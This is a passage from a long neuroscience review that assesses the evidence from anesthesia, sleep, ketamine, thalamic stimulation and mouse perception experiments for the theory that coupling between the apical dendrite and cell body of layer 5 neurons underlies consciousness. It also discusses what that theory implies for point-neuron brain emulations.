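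### Out of step with the cell body

Suzuki and Larkum triggered activity in the tuft. Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022), in *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, instead recorded the cells' spontaneous activity. They used calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent molecule brightens when calcium enters an active cell. Kordas (2026), in the review *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reports that the study used nine awake mice and eight for each anesthetic.

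Under every anesthetic tested, layer 5 pyramidal cells became active together over large distances. No other type of cortical cell did so consistently. The change coincided with the loss of consciousness and reversed as the mice recovered. Activity was also synchronized among the apical dendrites and among the basal dendrites, but only the basal dendrites were synchronized with the cell bodies.

This is good evidence for DIT because the decoupling appears in spontaneous activity and the change in layer 5 comes at the right moment. But layer 5 cells also synchronize under anesthesia, and Bharioke and colleagues suggest that this synchrony may contribute to unconsciousness. If the cortex's main output cells all fire in unison, they can send very little information, whether or not their tufts are connected. The two changes may be related, since cells that no longer respond to their own feedback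 might fall into a common rhythm. The imaging can't show which change comes first. It also can't show whether a particular calcium spike reached the cell body, because calcium signals last much longer than action potentials.

Newer work supports the claim that layer 5 is special. *Subtype-specific modulation of inhibitory interneurons by general anesthetics* (2026) followed about 650 excitatory cells in layer 2/3 under each of isoflurane, propofol and ketamine, with eight mice per drug. All three drugs made these cells less active and less synchronous.

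### The same drugs in a dish

The simplest explanation for decoupling would be that anesthetics act directly on the dendrite. Potez and Larkum had tested this in brain slices in 2008, in *Effect of Common Anesthetics on Dendritic Properties*. They recorded from the dendrite and cell body of single layer 5 neurons and triggered calcium spikes either by injecting current into the dendrite or by making the cell body fire a rapid train of action potentials. The critical frequency is the rate at which such a train begins to trigger calcium spikes, so a higher critical frequency means a less excitable dendrite. The figures below are from their summary of the slice results and give the change from the same cells without the drug.

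| Drug | Critical frequency | Calcium spike size, triggered by a train | Calcium spike size, triggered by dendritic current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urethane | +24% | −39% | −34% |
| Pentobarbital | +16% | −52% | −43% |
| Ketamine/xylazine | −22% | +81% | +107% |

The calcium spike figures come from only three to five cells each, and the critical frequencies from 12 to 16, but the directions are clear and all of these changes were statistically significant. Although urethane weakened calcium spikes and ketamine with xylazine nearly doubled them, both decoupled the dendrites in Suzuki and Larkum's mice.

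Potez and Larkum then tested the drugs in living rats. Each drug had the same direct effect as in the slices, but under all three the dendrites were less excitable overall than dendrites in a slice. This suggests that anesthetics decouple dendrites in a living animal mainly by acting on the rest of the brain, for example by reducing the thalamic input or acetylcholine that the dendrites need. That agrees with the results from blocking receptors and silencing the thalamus. However, the comparison is limited because a living brain differs from a slice in many ways besides the anesthetic, and the study had no awake rats as a control.

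### Other ways to lose feedback

The case for DIT draws on the broader finding that anesthesia weakens feedback signals more than feedforward ones. Kordas describes recordings from 18 surgical patients. While they were awake, feedback from the front of the brain to the parietal cortex, further back, was stronger than signals in the opposite direction. Propofol or sevoflurane weakened this feedback, and it recovered when the patients became responsive again. Decoupling would explain why anesthesia weakens feedback more, since feedback tends to arrive at the apical tuft.

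Other mechanisms could explain it too. Several anesthetics interfere with the proteins that release transmitter at synapses, so feedback may already be weaker when it reaches the dendrite. Kordas also cites an experiment in which isoflurane reduced feedback from higher to lower parts of the fly brain and left feedforward signals fairly intact. Flies have no layer 5 pyramidal cells, so something other than apical decoupling must be able to produce the same pattern, and mammals may have that mechanism as well.

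Anesthetics can also act on the cell body. In slices of mouse auditory cortex, sevoflurane gradually stopped layer 5 cells from firing repeatedly, partly through a potassium channel called Kv1.2. A cell in that condition couldn't produce a burst even if a calcium spike arrived at full strength, so a lack of bursts under anesthesia is poor evidence of decoupling by itself. This effect can't fully explain the 2020 result, though, because Suzuki and Larkum saw the signal fade along the dendrite before it reached the cell body.

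The order of events is another problem for the decoupling account. Kordas reports that in rats falling asleep or going under propofol, fast activity changed in the central medial thalamus before it changed in the cortex. With another sedative, dexmedetomidine, the two changed at about the same time. Where the thalamus changes first, decoupling could be one of several effects of losing input from the thalamus, and a different effect might cause unconsciousness.

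### Busy dendrites in sleep

Suzuki and Aru argue that decoupling is the common mechanism of anesthesia and dreamless sleep. If they are right, the side effects of drugs matter much less. Their evidence is a 2017 study of memory, not consciousness, by Seibt, Richard and colleagues, *Cortical dendritic activity correlates with spindle-rich oscillations during sleep in rodents*. A sleep spindle is a run of brain waves at 9 to 16 cycles per second, lasting half a second to three seconds. Spindles occur in non-REM sleep, when vivid dreams are least common.

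Researchers used an optical fibre at the surface of the cortex to record calcium signals from hundreds of layer 5 dendrites at once in freely moving rats. Activity was greatest during a spindle-rich stage, about 44 seconds long, at the end of episodes of non-REM sleep. They then imaged 142 single apical dendrites in mice and found the same peak. The dendrites were least active when the mice were awake. In two other rats, electrodes next to 23 layer 5 cell bodies recorded no significant change in firing during spindles.

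So the dendrites became more active without making the cells fire more. This is what decoupling would look like, but Seibt and colleagues inferred it by comparing dendrites in some animals with cell bodies in others, and a modest change could easily go undetected in 23 cells from two rats. When they imaged calcium in cell bodies, most of the signals did rise a little with spindle activity. They attribute this to inhibitory neurons that had taken up the calcium indicator, and the pattern disappeared when they imaged only layer 5 pyramidal cells.

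Even if the dendrites decouple during spindles, they may do so by a different mechanism than under anesthesia. Seibt and colleagues suspect that inhibition around the cell body blocks the effect of unusually active dendrites, whereas in the anesthetized mice the signal died out along the dendrite. Spindles are also brief, and a sleeper doesn't become conscious in the gaps between them. DIT can explain dreamless sleep only if the dendrites stay decoupled throughout, and the spindle recordings don't show whether they do.

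### Dreams and apical drive

Most vivid dreams occur in REM sleep, when sleepers are conscious of a great deal but hardly aware of their surroundings. If experience requires coupling, the apical dendrites must be coupled during dreams.

Apical drive, in which apical input alone makes a cell fire, could explain dreaming. In REM sleep, the brain releases a lot of acetylcholine, which should keep apical dendrites coupled, while little sensory information reaches the cortex. If coupling is strong enough, a cell that normally responds to faces could fire because memory or emotion had excited its tuft, and the sleeper would see a face in the dream.

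Sleep recordings fit part of the decoupling account. *REM sleep promotes experience-dependent dendritic spine elimination in the mouse cortex* (2020) found that calcium spikes in the tufts of layer 5 cells were more frequent and longer in REM sleep than in non-REM sleep or quiet wakefulness, in both visual and frontal cortex. Seibt and colleagues found that calcium in layer 5 cell bodies also peaked in REM sleep. The apical dendrites could be driving the cell bodies, but separate causes acting on each could produce the same activity.

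*Paradoxical somatodendritic decoupling supports cortical plasticity during REM sleep* (2022) reports results that fit poorly with DIT. Pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex of mice were decoupled during REM sleep, the stage of sleep most associated with experience. One set of inhibitory neurons suppressed the cell bodies, while another set released the dendrites from inhibition. Signals from the central medial thalamus drove most of this change, although DIT predicts that thalamic input keeps cells coupled.

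A defender of DIT can reply that dreams depend on sensory areas, where cells might be coupled while those in the prefrontal cortex are not. That would fit with the poor judgement people show in dreams. Researchers could test this by using Suzuki and Larkum's light probe on the visual cortex of a sleeping mouse and comparing REM with non-REM sleep. DIT predicts that light on the tuft will make the cells fire in REM sleep, and if it doesn't, DIT can no longer explain dreams.

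### Ketamine, and the difference between unconscious and cut off

The drug ketamine provides a similar test. Kordas reports that volunteers who had stopped responding under ketamine later described vivid experiences, unlike volunteers given propofol or xenon. The ketamine volunteers' cortex also kept producing complex responses to stimulation. If ketamine decouples dendrites in people, as ketamine with xylazine does in mice, then experience can continue without that coupling.

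That conclusion would be premature, because xylazine is itself a sedative and the doses in mice are large. In *Catecholamine modulation of frontal cortical ignition during wakefulness, sleep and anesthesia* (2026), 100 mg of ketamine and 10 mg of xylazine per kilogram reduced activity in visual and frontal cortex below its level in non-REM sleep. The ketamine volunteers' cortex was much more active, and Suzuki and Larkum's mice may well have been unconscious. A much better test would measure coupling under ketamine alone, at a dose that leaves the cortex active.

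The human evidence on feedback is harder to dismiss. Patients who became unresponsive on ketamine also lost feedback from the front of the brain to the parietal cortex, while feedforward signals were fairly well preserved. If those patients were having experiences like those the volunteers described, experience can survive a large loss of feedback.

Dreamers and people on ketamine are conscious but cut off from their surroundings, so decoupling may mark disconnection from the environment rather than the loss of experience. This would fit the anatomy, because a cell that can't combine feedback with sensory input can't use the feedback to interpret that input. According to Kordas, studies that repeatedly woke people from sleep or sedation found that several features of the electroencephalogram (EEG, the brain's electrical activity at the scalp) that researchers had taken as signs of unconsciousness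 were often signs of disconnection as well. In a trial with 160 men, the thalamus's energy use also differed between connected and disconnected states under three drugs, though not under a form of ketamine.

Researchers usually judge whether a mouse is unconscious from its behaviour, such as whether it turns over when placed on its back. Mice can't report whether they were dreaming, so recordings from their dendrites can't distinguish an animal with no experience from one that is having experiences but is unaware of its surroundings.

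### Waking monkeys through the thalamus

If the thalamus keeps dendrites coupled, stimulating it should help wake an anesthetized animal. Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues tested this in macaques in *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex* (2020). They electrically stimulated the central lateral thalamus, whose fibres spread widely over the cortex, while the monkeys were under stable anesthesia. The monkeys roused, and their brain activity became more like that of an awake animal. Across different states, firing in the central lateral thalamus and in the deep layers of the cortex rose and fell with the level of consciousness.

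The effect depended on where the electrodes were and how fast they pulsed. *Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness* (2024) shows an example at 50 pulses per second and maps 90 stimulation sites in one monkey. In *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* (2022), a different team also roused macaques by stimulating the central thalamus. This restored the brain's response when a series of sounds broke its pattern, which anesthesia abolishes. Stimulating the ventrolateral thalamus, which is involved in movement, did not have comparable effects.

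DIT predicts these results, but so does any rival theory in which consciousness needs wide communication between the cortex and thalamus. The deep layers contain many cells besides layer 5 neurons, and apical input may not have caused the increased firing there. Suzuki and Aru leave it to future studies to determine whether central thalamic stimulation works by restoring coupling. They also note that stimulation has only partially restored consciousness in monkeys and patients, and take this as a sign that the cortex has to contribute something more.

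In *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022) discuss how stimulation can also lower consciousness, depending on its target and settings. They note that the non-specific effects of anesthetics make drug results hard to interpret. This finding may be more useful for DIT because an electrode avoids those effects. If dendrites decoupled when stimulation made a monkey less conscious, the case for DIT would no longer depend on drugs, although the electrode would still change much more than coupling.

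### Layer 5 cells that deepen anesthesia

In the most surprising recent result, isoflurane activated some neurons in the prefrontal cortex, particularly layer 5 cells that send their axons out of the cortex, much like the cells that Crick and Koch had linked to awareness. Wasilczuk, Takekawa and colleagues (2025) report this in *Convergent Control of NREM Sleep and Anesthesia*, where they looked for neurons that the drug makes more active. Most cortical cells went quiet, including every cell they imaged in the touch area.

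The team tagged these neurons and switched them on with an engineered receptor. In mice under a steady dose of isoflurane, switching the cells on reduced the animals' chance of righting themselves by more than half. Switching the cells on in undisturbed mice produced more and deeper non-REM sleep. Switching them off under anesthesia partly reversed isoflurane's effect on the EEG.

Tests of the tagged neurons' electrical properties and gene activity showed that most were layer 5 cells of the type whose axons leave the forebrain. To check this, the team imaged prefrontal cells of that type in another line of mice, and 84 percent were more active under isoflurane than when the mice were awake.

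Under DIT, consciousness requires layer 5 firing that combines apical with basal input, so more firing doesn't always mean more consciousness. Cells driven by an engineered receptor may lack that combination. These cells also send axons to the thalamic reticular nucleus, which inhibits the rest of the thalamus, so they could be shutting down the loop that the theory depends on. Still, the general claim that layer 5 output sustains consciousness now needs an exception for at least these prefrontal cells.

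The result also raises a more specific problem for DIT. The engineered receptor activates the same signalling protein, Gq, as mGluR1 and mGluR5, the receptors that Suzuki and Aru suggest keep dendrites coupled. If that pathway were enough to restore coupling, and coupling were enough to restore consciousness, switching on the receptor should have made the anesthesia at least slightly lighter, but the effect went in the opposite direction. Wasilczuk and colleagues were not testing DIT, and their experiment is only a rough test of it, because the receptor excites the whole cell and they targeted a small population of cells in one region.

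Cichon and colleagues (2025), in *Nitrous oxide activates layer 5 prefrontal neurons via SK2 channel inhibition*, found that nitrous oxide made layer 5 cells in the cingulate cortex fire in what looked like bursts, but not the layer 5 cells that project out of the forebrain. At the 50 percent dose they used, unrestrained mice moved more than usual and showed no signs of sedation, so the result isn't evidence of bursting without consciousness. It does show that we can't infer from isoflurane how other anesthetic gases affect layer 5.

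Absence seizures may offer a way to study the question without drugs. *Interpretable Machine Learning Identifies an Emergent Absence Seizure Mechanism* (2026) found that communication between cortical areas breaks down during these seizures, and that the posterior thalamic nucleus controls the strength of feedback between the motor and touch areas. It proposes that absence seizures and anesthesia disrupt the same circuit, through the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells. Phillips, Bachmann and Storm used absence epilepsy to argue that dendrites can be too strongly coupled for consciousness. The two accounts can't both be right about the same moment in a seizure, and recordings from the dendrite and cell body of a single neuron could show which one is.

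### The experiment that would decide

The mouse experiments show that anesthesia blocks a pathway from the tuft to the cell body, and that the block begins and ends at about the same time as unresponsiveness. To show that the block causes unconsciousness, someone would have to change the coupling without altering the rest of the anesthetized brain.

Two existing results come close. Suzuki and Aru cite an experiment in which activating acetylcholine receptors in the prefrontal cortex with a drug made animals emerge from anesthesia faster. DIT predicts this, but such a drug also makes cells more excitable in general. Kordas describes an attempt to activate layer 5 cells under anesthesia. It replaced slow waves with steady firing in one hemisphere but did not bring back behaviour, perhaps because it reached only half the brain, or because steady firing cannot replace a response to feedback.

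A better experiment would keep one group of animals on a constant dose of anesthetic and restore coupling across most of the cortex, using a tool that acts only in the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells. The light probe would confirm that input to the tuft was making the cells fire again. A second group would get the same dose and the same increase in layer 5 firing, but produced at the cell body so that the dendrites stayed decoupled. If only the first group woke up, coupling would have an effect that extra firing alone doesn't. If neither did, coupling might still be necessary for consciousness, but restoring it wouldn't be enough.

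The reverse experiment would test whether coupling is necessary. Researchers would decouple the apical dendrites throughout the cortex of an awake animal, without an anesthetic and without silencing the cells' responses to basal input. DIT predicts that the animal would lose consciousness. If it kept exploring, learning and responding flexibly to new situations, that would cast serious doubt on the first premise of the argument against point-neuron emulations.

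The version of this experiment most informative about emulation would add one more condition. While an anesthetized animal's dendrites stayed decoupled, electrodes or light would make each cell body fire the bursts that coupling would have produced, at the same times. If the animal woke, that would indicate that waking requires the bursts but not the dendritic events that normally cause them. A defender of the constituent reading could still maintain that the animal was behaving normally without experience. Everyone else would have good reason to think that a point neuron with a rule for bursting can adequately replace a dendrite, at least for waking up. The experiment is far beyond present methods because it would require controlling millions of cells individually and knowing in advance what each would have done.

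## How apical activity bears on perception and how independent it is of the cell body

Researchers can alter the apical dendrites in a small patch of cortex while an awake mouse performs a task, though they cannot yet control every burst in a cortex. These experiments test the second premise of the argument against point-neuron emulations, that coupling contributes something experience needs. Recordings from awake animals also help show how much a point-neuron model leaves out. If activity in the apical dendrite nearly always matches activity in the cell body, a model with one voltage may lose less than the anatomy suggests.

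### A faint touch on a whisker

Humboldt University of Berlin's *Dendritic Dynamics and the Perceptual Threshold* describes a project to test what it calls the "Dendrite Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that perception depends on calcium spikes, which sensory input and feedback produce together in pyramidal cells. If so, calcium spikes should matter most around the perceptual threshold, the strength at which an animal starts to notice a stimulus.

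In *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception* (2016), Takahashi, Oertner and colleagues studied this threshold in mice that had learned to respond when a whisker moved. Some movements were too weak to detect and others were easy. During the task, the team imaged calcium in the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells in the touch area of the cortex. In a subset of these cells, the dendritic signal followed the mouse's chance of responding. Larkum's conference abstract of the same title reports that, once the stimulus passed threshold, an increase in the signal in about 20 percent of the cells and a decrease in about 5 percent predicted the response.

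The team then suppressed the part of the apical dendrite where calcium spikes start, and the mice needed a stronger touch to respond. When the team excited it with light, a weaker touch was enough. The light also made mice lick when nothing had touched the whisker. Aru and colleagues suggest that these mice felt an illusory touch, an interpretation they call "bold but highly plausible".

Recordings from electrodes beside the cell bodies linked the dendrites to the cells' output. According to the description of these results in *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* (Whyte, Müller and colleagues, 2025), layer 5 cells fired bursts on trials when the mouse responded, whether or not there had been a touch, but not when it held back. Blocking the posteromedial thalamus also raised the threshold. Suzuki and Larkum silenced the same nucleus to decouple dendrites in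 their work on anesthesia.

These experiments are much better evidence for the second premise than anything from anesthesia, because the mice stayed awake and their behaviour changed in both directions. But they don't establish that feedback was responsible. Larkum points out that the 2016 study didn't identify the source of the input to the dendrites. The timing is uncertain too. The review *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* reports that in its team's own recordings, feedback arrived too long after the sensory signal for the two to combine within the narrow window Larkum had proposed.

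Whyte and colleagues, who include Aru and Larkum, reproduced the threshold shifts in a simulated loop of cortex and thalamus. In the simulation, inhibiting the dendrites made calcium spikes harder to start, while inhibiting the thalamus mainly weakened the connection between dendrite and cell body. Both raised the threshold by a similar amount, so a shift in threshold alone doesn't show whether the dendrites are less active or less strongly connected to the cell body.

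The simulation counted a touch as detected whenever the layer 5 cells fired enough action potentials in the following second. Calcium spikes affected detection only by adding to the number of action potentials. The mouse results therefore fit the gate reading, and none of them requires calcium spikes to matter apart from their effect on firing.

### Cells that send their axons out of the cortex

Layer 5 has two classes of pyramidal cell. The first sends axons to targets below the cortex, such as the higher-order thalamus, the brainstem and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that combines the senses and helps guide behaviour. The second connects cortical areas with one another. Both classes also reach the striatum. *Neocortical layer 5 subclasses* (Moberg and Takahashi, 2022) describes large differences between their dendrites. Cells of the first class have a thick apical dendrite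 with many branches in layer 1. In slices of rodent prefrontal cortex, strong current into that dendrite reliably triggered calcium spikes and bursts. The same current made cells of the second class fire directly, without a calcium spike.

Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues (2020), in *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception*, repeated the whisker experiment in mouse lines that let them study subcortically and cortically projecting cells separately. They found that dendritic activity in the subcortically projecting cells "almost exclusively determined" whether mice detected the touch. According to *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception*, exciting those dendrites with light made detection more likely, while exciting the dendrites of cortically projecting cells had no effect.

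The team also looked at where the relevant signals went. Moberg and Takahashi report that silencing the cells' output in the superior colliculus raised the threshold, and that cells projecting to the posteromedial thalamus also regulated it. Output to the pons, a relay to the cerebellum, wasn't necessary, and output to the striatum played little or no part.

The thalamic result fits the loop that DIT proposes. The null result in cortically projecting cells is less informative than it looks. If their dendrites seldom produce calcium spikes, exciting the dendrites may have had little effect on the cells' output, and other parts of the cortex may still depend on their signals.

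The superior colliculus result is more ambiguous for a theory of consciousness. A burst that reaches the colliculus might make the mouse more likely to feel the touch, or it might make a touch more likely to trigger a lick without changing what the mouse feels.

### What a lick can show

Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such tasks, separates how well an animal can distinguish a stimulus from nothing from how readily it responds. The first quantity is

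$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of touches that the mouse responds to, $F$ is the share of empty trials on which it responds, and $z$ converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations on a bell curve. A mouse that responds to 50 percent of faint touches and on 10 percent of empty trials has a $d'$ of about 1.3. If light on the dendrites raises these figures to 65 and 18 percent, the mouse responds to more touches, but its $d'$ is still about 1.3, so it is no better at telling a touch from no touch.

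Those percentages are invented, but hits and false alarms did rise together in the real experiment, so some of the change could be greater readiness to lick. The light could also have added a faint illusory touch to every trial. The calculation can't distinguish these explanations, because both would have the same effect on the two rates.

*The role of transthalamic pathways in perception* describes a study in which the dendrites of subcortically projecting cells became more active in connection with reward as mice learned, while those of cortically projecting cells kept a stable response to the stimulus. A dendritic signal that predicts licking may therefore also partly reflect the touch's value to the mouse.

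Even a real change in sensitivity would not show that experience changed, because people with blindsight can detect stimuli they report not seeing. The mice responded only by licking, which does not indicate whether a detected touch felt like anything.

Better tasks could remove some of these problems. Shining light on the apical dendrites during a task with a delayed cue, like the one in the crow experiment, would show whether the dendrites affect the judgement or only the lick. Another option is visual rivalry, in which the picture stays the same while perception switches between two interpretations. Whyte and colleagues' simulation also produced such switches without any change to its settings, and they note that researchers can now study one kind of rivalry in mice. If altering the dendrites changed which interpretation the animal followed, a general readiness to respond would be a poor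 explanation for the result.

### The brain's response to a tone that people notice

Experimenters can ask people what they noticed, but usually can't record from single dendrites at the same time. *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity* tries to use a model to link what people report to what their dendrites do. Its data come from people who listened for a repeated tone among random tones while sensors outside the head measured the magnetic fields of the auditory cortex. The cortex produced an extra wave between about 100 and 300 ms after the tone when listeners detected it, but not when they missed it.

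Currents along the apical dendrites of thousands of pyramidal cells generate most of this signal, so its shape gives some clues about where the cells received input. The modellers simulated a patch of cortex and adjusted the timing and strength of its inputs to match the recordings. For missed tones, they used an input near the cell bodies at about 47 ms and one to the apical dendrites at about 84 ms. Adding a second apical input at about 169 ms reproduced the extra wave and made the simulated layer 5 cells fire bursts.

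They compared this explanation with three others. The table shows how much of the variation in the recordings each model explained, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Explanation of the wave for heard tones | Fit, missed tones | Fit, heard tones |
|---|---|---|
| Second, later apical input | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Stronger inhibition at the cell body | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| A single apical input, absent for missed tones | 0.08 | 0.90 |
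| The same, followed by another input near the cell body | 0.08 | 0.89 |

All four models do well on the heard tones, and the preferred model does better mostly on the missed ones. Three of the four rely on apical input, so the main alternative is inhibition at the cell body. The modellers reject it partly because it stopped layer 5 cells from firing, which they think can't be right given the mouse experiments. That is sensible, but it means the human result depends on the mouse results and isn't independent support for them. The model shows that extra apical input could produce the wave, but not that this input made people hear the tone.

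A point neuron has no length for current to flow along, so an emulation made of point neurons would not produce this wave directly. Its builders would have to estimate the wave from the cells' activity before they could compare it with a recording from a person.

### Dendrites and cell bodies in step

Most of the evidence on whether apical dendrites have signals of their own comes from imaging the dendrite and cell body of the same neuron in an awake animal. Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2019), in *Widespread and Highly Correlated Somato-dendritic Activity in Cortical Layer 5 Neurons*, imaged calcium in layer 5 cells of the primary visual cortex while mice ran or rested on a treadmill. Their microscope switched focus about 15 times a second between the cell body and the upper part of the apical trunk, roughly 360 µm away.

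The dendrite was active in 156 of 157 pairs, although the researchers had expected dendritic events in only some cells, under special conditions. About 97 percent of the calcium activity in either part, measured by size and duration together, overlapped with activity in the other. Films and running made the cells more active but did not change the correlation.

The 97 percent figure overstates the agreement, because separate calcium events ran together into some signals that lasted for minutes. When the team considered only periods of rising calcium, 84 percent of the dendritic rises in a typical cell had a matching rise in the cell body, and 73 percent of the rises in the cell body had a match in the dendrite.

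They also tested in slices what caused the signals. The dendrite brightened when it produced its own spike and when the cell body fired a train at 200 action potentials per second, but not when the cell body fired at 50 per second. Even in the cell body, the indicator barely responded to single or slow action potentials, so the method compares dendritic spikes only with fast firing.

Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort (2019), in *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons*, studied the same layer and area, also in awake mice. They followed the signal into the tuft, using a more sensitive calcium indicator for part of the work. Activity in branches of the same tuft was almost perfectly correlated, at 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement. Fewer than 3 percent of events appeared in one branch and not in another, and many of those were so faint that they were detected in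 both when the threshold was lowered slightly.

Nearly every event in the tuft also appeared in the cell body, but about 40 percent of the events in the cell body faded before they reached the far end of the tuft. Most of those that faded were small and probably came from slow firing. A few were large, which suggests that something was actively blocking them on the way up.

The correlation doesn't show that the tuft is a faint copy of the cell body or that a model can do without it, because it doesn't show which part drove the other. In the slices, input to either end could produce matching signals at both. Suppose a cell has a calcium spike only when feedback arrives just after the cell body fires, and each calcium spike causes a burst. Dendritic events and bursts would match perfectly, even though feedback determined which responses became bursts. DIT predicts close agreement in an awake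 animal, because it holds that the tuft and cell body are coupled in that state.

The two studies suggest that in the visual cortex of awake mice, the tuft rarely produces large events while the cell body stays silent.

### Voltage in a smaller cell

Calcium is an indirect measure of voltage. Calcium channels respond steeply to small differences in voltage, and calcium spreads about 100,000 times more slowly along a dendrite than voltage does, so two branches at similar voltages can show quite different calcium signals.

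In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) measured voltage itself in several apical branches and the cell body at once. They recorded from anesthetized and quietly awake mice, using cells in layer 2/3 of the touch area because the method reaches only a few hundred micrometres into the brain. They concluded that voltage is largely shared across the apical branches. In awake mice they saw about 77 back-propagating action potentials a minute, compared with about 3 brief events confined to a branch, and none of these local events triggered an action potential in the cell body.

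"Largely shared" is a fair summary for the anesthetized mice but overstates the result for the awake ones. For branches more than 300 µm apart, the correlation was 0.73 under anesthesia and 0.50 in waking. Measurement noise would have limited the correlation between even identical signals to about 0.94 under anesthesia and 0.85 in waking. Dividing by these limits gives rough corrected correlations of 0.78 and 0.59. Squaring those shows that the branches shared about 60 percent of their variation under anesthesia and 35 percent in waking.

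Even the shared activity doesn't necessarily mean that the branches are tightly coupled. When the team aimed light at one branch, the voltage rose mainly in that branch. They infer that the branches are usually active together more because they receive similar input than because current flows freely between them. Cornejo and colleagues also found local voltage differences, in the basal dendrites of layer 2/3 cells in anesthetized mice. After a puff of air on the whiskers, the voltage rose by an estimated 22 mV on average in active spines, 15 mV in the dendrite beside them and about 2 mV in the cell body. Dendrites can evidently hold different voltages in different places, even if their inputs often produce similar ones.

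Wong-Campos and colleagues found the strongest sign that dendrites behave separately in signals travelling from the cell body to the dendrites. When a cell began to fire, the first action potential reached the far dendrites at about half the size of later ones. Action potentials 50 to 100 ms after firing began were slightly larger than normal, and then the size settled. The far dendrites therefore receive a signal that emphasises increases in firing, which a single voltage for the whole cell can't represent.

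It is uncertain whether any of this holds for layer 5. Layer 2/3 cells are shorter, and isoflurane decouples apical dendrites in layer 5 but not in layer 2/3, so apical dendrites in the two layers may be controlled differently.

### Signals that start in the tuft

The best evidence for local events comes from *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex* (Fişek, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023). Fişek and colleagues imaged calcium in the tufts of layer 5 cells that project from the primary visual cortex of mice to other cortical areas. They counted 50 events that stayed within a short stretch of dendrite, in 13 of the 24 branches they imaged. These events covered about 11 µm on average, similar to NMDA spikes in slices.

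These events were most common when the mouse saw a pattern that covered the area around a cell's receptive field (the part of the scene to which the cell responds) but left the receptive field itself blank. A pattern inside the receptive field produced hardly any. This matches the wiring the team had mapped, in which feedback from a neighbouring visual area mostly excites cells whose receptive fields are elsewhere in the scene. Stimulating cells in that area could also trigger local events directly.

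This seems to contradict the 2019 finding that branches hardly ever act alone. Magnification may partly explain the difference, because an event 11 µm long is easy to miss in a signal averaged over a whole branch, and the cells may also differ. Fişek and colleagues found these events in the class of cell whose dendrites made no difference to detecting a touch. The two results are compatible because the brain areas and tasks were different, but nobody has yet shown that such small events affect what an animal perceives.

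Larger dendritic events can also differ from the cell body's activity. Fişek and colleagues found that the size of the pattern affected dendritic activity in 30 of 57 cells, even after they subtracted the part predicted from the cell body's activity.

In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) looked at subcortically projecting layer 5 cells in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. Mice heard a tone that signalled whether to lick left or right, then a second sound that signalled when to go. Calcium activity in tufts and cell bodies rose about equally with the go signal. Activity linked to the tongue touching the spout doubled in the cell bodies but hardly changed in the tufts. After the researchers moved the spouts, so that the mice had to learn a new movement, the tufts showed additional activity when a mouse corrected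 a mistake.

The team imaged tufts and cell bodies on alternate days, so they compared two populations rather than the tuft and cell body of the same neuron. Tufts had about 58 percent as many events as cell bodies, close to the 62 percent that Francioni and colleagues had measured in visual cortex. If the events that fade on the way to the tuft are mainly those tied to movement, tuft activity would appear less related to movement even without a separate signal to the tufts. That could explain the first difference, but it poorly explains the activity during corrections, which was stronger in the tufts.

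*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a study of learning, avoids this problem by comparing the two ends of the same cell. The team trained six mice to rotate a picture using only their brain activity. The picture turned one way when a few chosen layer 5 cells in the retrosplenial cortex became more active, and the other way when a second group did. The team imaged calcium in the far part of each cell's apical trunk and in the lower part, which served as a stand-in for the cell body.

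Dendritic and somatic events nearly always coincided, as in the earlier studies, but their relative sizes varied widely. The team fitted a line to predict the dendritic signal from the somatic one and measured how far each event fell above or below it. In about a fifth of 466 cells, the preceding activity of surrounding neurons helped predict this difference. Predictions for those cells were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The effect is small for any single event, although the team could observe only some of the neurons that send input to each cell.

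The differences also had a pattern that would be useful for learning. When the picture was turning towards its target, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the cells that had to be more active and relatively weak in those that had to be less active. When it turned away, the pattern reversed. A single signal broadcast to every cell, such as a general reward, couldn't produce this pattern. When the researchers switched on inhibitory neurons in layer 1, the pattern disappeared and the mice learned poorly.

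Anesthesia strongly reduced the dendritic signal relative to the somatic one. This fits a loss of feedback to the tuft, which isn't quite the same as the tuft decoupling from the cell body. Francioni and colleagues leave open how much the dendritic signals affect a cell's immediate activity rather than change its synapses for later. If they mainly change synapses, a point-neuron emulation could perceive normally at first but have trouble learning.

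### Human dendrites

All the cellular recordings from living brains in this section come from mice. *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity* points out that apical dendrites are longer in humans and more electrically separated from the cell body. A calcium spike should therefore be less likely to make the cell body fire. Moberg and Takahashi describe recordings from surgically removed human tissue in which input to the far dendrites of subcortically projecting cells had very little effect on the cell body, even when the dendrites produced spikes.

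A model with one voltage represents a more isolated dendrite less accurately. But if the dendrite seldom affects the cell's output, leaving it out would also do less harm to the rest of the brain. On the gate reading, the second point matters more, and it is a problem for DIT itself, which was based on rodent cells whose two ends are strongly connected.

DIT's defenders can reasonably reply that a slice of removed tissue has lost the thalamic input and the normal supply of acetylcholine that coupling is supposed to need. Human dendrites that look decoupled in a dish might therefore still be coupled in an awake person. But by the same reasoning, slice recordings can't confirm that human cells couple as the theory requires.

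### How many separate parts the awake data call for

The correlation between two branches doesn't show how many compartments a model needs, because branches with separate voltages still behave alike when they receive the same input. It would be more useful to find out which of the observed differences a model with fewer compartments could reproduce.

| Finding | Cells | What a model needs to reproduce it |
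|---|---|---|
| Tuft branches nearly always act together | Layer 5, visual cortex | One part for the whole tuft |
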